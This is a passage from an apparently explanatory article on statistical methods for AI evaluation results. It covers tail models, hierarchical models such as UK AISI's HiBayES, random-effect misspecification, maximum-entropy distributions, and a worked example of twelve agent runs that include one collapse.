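P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law with exponent 1/ξ, a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum, and as ξ approaches zero the tail becomes exponential. The straight line that Jones and colleagues fitted to their ten riskiest queries corresponds to ξ = 0.

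Few results exceed a high threshold, so ξ is hard to estimate precisely. If k results exceed it, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. For an exponential tail with ten results above the threshold, a typical 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.62 to 0.62. That range includes both tails with a finite maximum (ξ < 0) and tails with infinite variance (ξ ≥ 0.5). To distinguish an exponential tail from a power law with exponent 5, an evaluator needs roughly 100 results above the threshold, or about 2,000 runs if the threshold cuts off the top 5%.

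### Matching the model to what is known

These checks are weak in small samples, so an evaluator has to rely more on what is known about the quantity. Arawjo's software package evalstats, presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), does this by choosing a method based on the type of data, the sample size and the set-up of the evaluation. It gives priority to methods that don't assume normality, because pass-or-fail results, ratings and bounded scores are rarely normal. Arawjo focuses mainly on samples of under 100, and he also warns against bootstrap intervals at those sizes because of how they performed in simulations.

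The main alternatives are:

| What the evaluator knows | Model | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are counts of successes | Binomial | Independent attempts with the same probability | Intervals too narrow if attempts share causes |
| Counts vary more than the binomial predicts | Beta-binomial | Success probabilities follow a beta distribution | Needs repeated attempts at each task |
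| Values are positive and errors are proportional | Normal on a log scale | Effects multiply | The estimated average depends heavily on the fitted spread |
| Most results are regular, with occasional outliers | Student's t | Outliers are equally likely on both sides | Small samples say little about the degrees of freedom |
| Results fall into related groups | Hierarchical model | Groups come from a common distribution | Needs many groups to estimate that distribution |
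| The question is about extremes | Threshold model | The tail keeps its shape beyond the data | Ignores most of the results |
| Very little | Cantelli's bound or a rank bound | A known standard deviation, or runs that are interchangeable | Wide limits |

For a single proportion, the binomial model leads to Wilson's interval or an exact one. Buran and Čadek found that a beta-binomial model suits repeated attempts by agents. The rank bound in the last row uses only the order of the results. If n past runs and the next one are interchangeable, and there are no ties, the next run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below all the earlier runs is 1/(n + 1). This holds for any distribution, but an evaluator needs 999 earlier runs to reduce that chance to one in 1,000.

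### What HiBayES does

HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), fits hierarchical models to evaluation results. It groups repeated attempts by item, items by benchmark, and benchmarks by domain, such as coding or reasoning. In the simplest version, the number of correct answers in domain j is binomial with success probability pⱼ, and the log-odds of success for each domain come from a shared normal distribution. The model estimates the mean and standard deviation of that distribution together with each pⱼ.

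Sharing a distribution pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose groups of tasks have true success rates that average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model solves 30% of the tasks in one group. If the group has ten tasks, the standard error of its score is about 15.5 points. On the percentage scale, the group's own result gets a weight of

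10²/(10² + 15.5²) = 0.29

and the estimate is about 51%. If the group has 1,000 tasks, the weight is 0.98 and the estimate stays close to 31%.

An example from Brewer shows why the groups need a shared distribution. If 100 unknown quantities are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, their average is almost certainly close to 50, with a standard deviation of only 2.9. An evaluator who used the same assumptions to describe ignorance about 100 success rates would be almost certain that their average was close to 50% before seeing any results.

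UK AISI first applied HiBayES to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimated accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and put overall performance midway between them, at about two-thirds. A simple average over all the items is higher, at about 78%, because it counts every item equally and most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES figure counts the two domains equally, so an evaluator could also get a figure close to it by averaging the two domain scores.

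The method made little difference for the separate domains. The normal 95% interval for coding is 44.2% to 49.8%, and HiBayES gives 44% to 49%. UK AISI reports that standard errors were much narrower than its 95% intervals, but a bar of one standard error is always about half as wide as a 95% interval from the same data. The HiBayES interval for overall performance is much wider and spans both domains. With only two domains, its width depends mostly on the starting assumptions. One of these gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, although the two domains turned out to be 1.8 apart.

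The second test compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o was better on DS-1000 (a coding benchmark) and BoolQ (a reading benchmark) according to both ordinary t-tests and HiBayES. UK AISI proposes treating two models as performing equally well if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is unreliable for small samples. A model with 5 correct answers out of 10 has an interval of about 23% to 77%, so under the rule it would count as equal to a model with 700 correct out of 1,000. Using an interval for the difference between the models avoids this mistake.

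HiBayES was more useful in the third test, which had 11,650 results from four models on the 165 tasks in GAIA, with about ten attempts at each task per setting. A single average for each model would have hidden how the benefit of extra reasoning varied with difficulty. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but it clearly helped o1 only on easy and medium ones. UK AISI also compared a beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort with a binomial model that left it out. Because these models also differ in their error distribution, the estimated effects are better evidence that effort matters than the comparison is.

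A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times as stable as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. A stable estimate can still be inaccurate, because shrinkage can keep it close to the wrong value.

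### When normal group effects are harmless

Hierarchical models often assume that group effects are normal on the log-odds scale. This scale keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it doesn't guarantee that the effects are normal. Statisticians have studied the consequences of assuming normality mainly with medical data, where the groups are patients or hospitals.

McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, found that the assumed shape of the distribution of group effects seldom matters for estimating the effect of something that varies within each group. One example in an evaluation is reasoning effort, when a model attempts each task at several effort levels. When they fitted blood-pressure data from 1,378 women with four assumed shapes, the estimated trend between visits stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 on the log-odds scale. In simulations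 where the group effects had a kurtosis of 44, assuming normality biased the estimated difference between two types of group by less than 5% and increased the squared error in predicting individual groups by 5% to 20%.

The average outcome is more sensitive. McCulloch and Neuhaus cite work in which a skewed distribution of group effects biased the model's intercept, which sets the average, by 20% or more. They also warn that a histogram of fitted group effects tends to resemble the assumed distribution rather than the true one, so a normal-looking histogram is weak evidence that the true effects are normal.

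Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, urge more caution. They assumed normal effects when the true effects followed a mixture of normal distributions, as task effects might if tasks fell into an easy cluster and a hard one. Prediction errors for individual groups were almost always larger, especially in small groups, although the prediction intervals still had about the right coverage overall. They recommend changing the model if the fitted effects look clearly non-normal. This is compatible with the earlier warning, because fitted effects that look non-normal even under a normal assumption are strong evidence against that assumption.

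A normal assumption is much riskier for predicting the worst group. Suppose failure rates vary across kinds of query, centred on 0.1% with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. Under a normal distribution, a new kind of query has about a 1 in 800,000 chance of a failure rate above 10%. Under a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the chance is about 1 in 1,150.

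### Maximum entropy without the normal distribution

An evaluator who wants to use maximum entropy can choose constraints that describe the tail directly. Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, did this for investors, who often face limits on large losses instead of on variance. They fix two facts about a return X: the probability ε that it falls to a threshold K or below, and its average ν when it does. These two constraints alone give no solution, because the entropy grows without limit as the probability above K spreads over a wider range. If the overall mean is also fixed, the solution consists of two exponential curves that start at K and run in opposite directions:

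- **Below K:** the density is proportional to e^(−(K − x)/(K − ν)), with total probability ε.
- **Above K:** the density is proportional to e^(−(x − K)/(m − K)), with total probability 1 − ε, where m is the average return above K.

Suppose an agent that runs an online shop loses $100 or more on 1% of days. It loses an average of $150 on those days and averages a profit of $10 a day overall. Under the maximum-entropy distribution consistent with these figures, the probability of losing more than $300 in a day is 0.01 × e^(−200/50), or about 1 in 5,500.

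No normal distribution fits all three facts. Geman and colleagues show that under a normal model the two tail constraints determine both the mean and the standard deviation. For the shop, the mean profit would be $243 and the standard deviation $148, but the actual average profit is $10.

The maximum-entropy distribution also has a flaw. Its density is highest just above the threshold, so under it the agent would lose between $50 and $100 on more than a third of days. As with the capped task times, this shape comes from the entropy calculation and not from anything the evaluator knows.

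Fixing an average logarithm gives a power law. Suppose a cost x is at least $1 and the evaluator knows only the average of ln x. The Lagrange condition is

−ln f(x) − 1 + a − z ln x = 0

so f(x) is proportional to x^(−z). If z = α + 1, then P(X > x) = x^(−α) and the average of ln x is 1/α. An average of 2/3 therefore gives α = 1.5, which is the cost distribution with infinite variance from the section on averages. Geman and colleagues obtain a power-law upper tail in the same way, by fixing the average of ln(1 + |X|) above K.

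*Zipf's law, power laws, and maximum entropy* (Visser, 2012) derives the same result for whole numbers, and shows that fixing the ordinary mean as well multiplies the power law by an exponentially declining factor. Visser warns that the method can fit almost anything if there is enough freedom to choose the constraints, which leaves it with almost no predictive power.

The lower limit of $1 also affects the predicted share of very expensive tasks. Suppose the evaluator learns that the standard deviation of ln x is 2/3 as well. With the limit, the solution is still the power law, and 0.1% of tasks cost more than $100. If costs can instead take any positive value, the solution is log-normal, and only about 2 in a billion tasks cost more than $100.

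### Twelve runs with one collapse

Suppose an agent scores 59, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 62, 63, 63, 64 and 65% in eleven runs, and 26% in a twelfth. The mean is 59% and the sample standard deviation is 10.5 points. The sample kurtosis is 9.6, close to 10.1, the maximum possible for twelve results. The evaluator wants to estimate the average score and the chance that another run will collapse (score below 40%).

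A normal model uses the sample mean and standard deviation. A Student's t model needs a number of degrees of freedom, and the table shows two choices. Three is within the range that Bailey found for scientific measurements, while one is close to the value that best fits these twelve scores. The mixture treats ordinary runs and collapses as separate cases, with a collapse probability of 1/12. The table uses the best-fitting value of every other parameter:

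| Model | Estimated average score | Chance that the next run collapses | Chance of a collapse in the next 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.0% | 3.5% | 35% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 62.0% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Student's t, 1 degree of freedom | No average exists (centre 62.0%) | 1.6% | 18% |
| Two-case mixture | 59.0% | 8.3% | 65% |

The estimated averages differ by 3 points, about one standard error of the sample mean, but the chances of another collapse differ by a factor of more than 150.

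Here the t distribution gives a lower chance of a collapse than the normal does, even though its tails are heavier. The 26% has little effect on its fit, so its scale stays at 1.7 points or less and a score of 40% is very far from its centre. The collapse widens the fitted normal, which therefore also gives a 15% chance of a score above 70%, although no run scored above 65%. If the evaluator discards the collapse and fits a normal model to the other eleven scores, the chance of another collapse falls to about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

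The mixture describes these scores best, but one collapse is weak evidence about how often collapses happen. The exact 95% interval for their probability runs from 0.2% to 38%. Over that range, the average score would fall from about 62% to 48%, even if every collapsed run scored 26%. A single collapse also gives no information about how much the scores of collapsed runs vary. The rank bound gives a 1 in 13 chance, or 7.7%, of a score below 26%. Arawjo's package requires at least 15 results, so it would report no statistics for these twelve runs.

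The collapsed run's log may be more informative than another statistical test. If a server failed and the evaluator has fixed it, the 62% average is the better guide to future runs. If the agent deleted its own work, the collapse belongs in the average as part of its performance. More runs would also help. Another 36 without a collapse would favour the t model, which gives a collapse a 0.05% chance in each run, over the mixture, which gives it 8.3%, by about 22 to 1. A collapse in the next run would favour the mixture by about 156 to 1.
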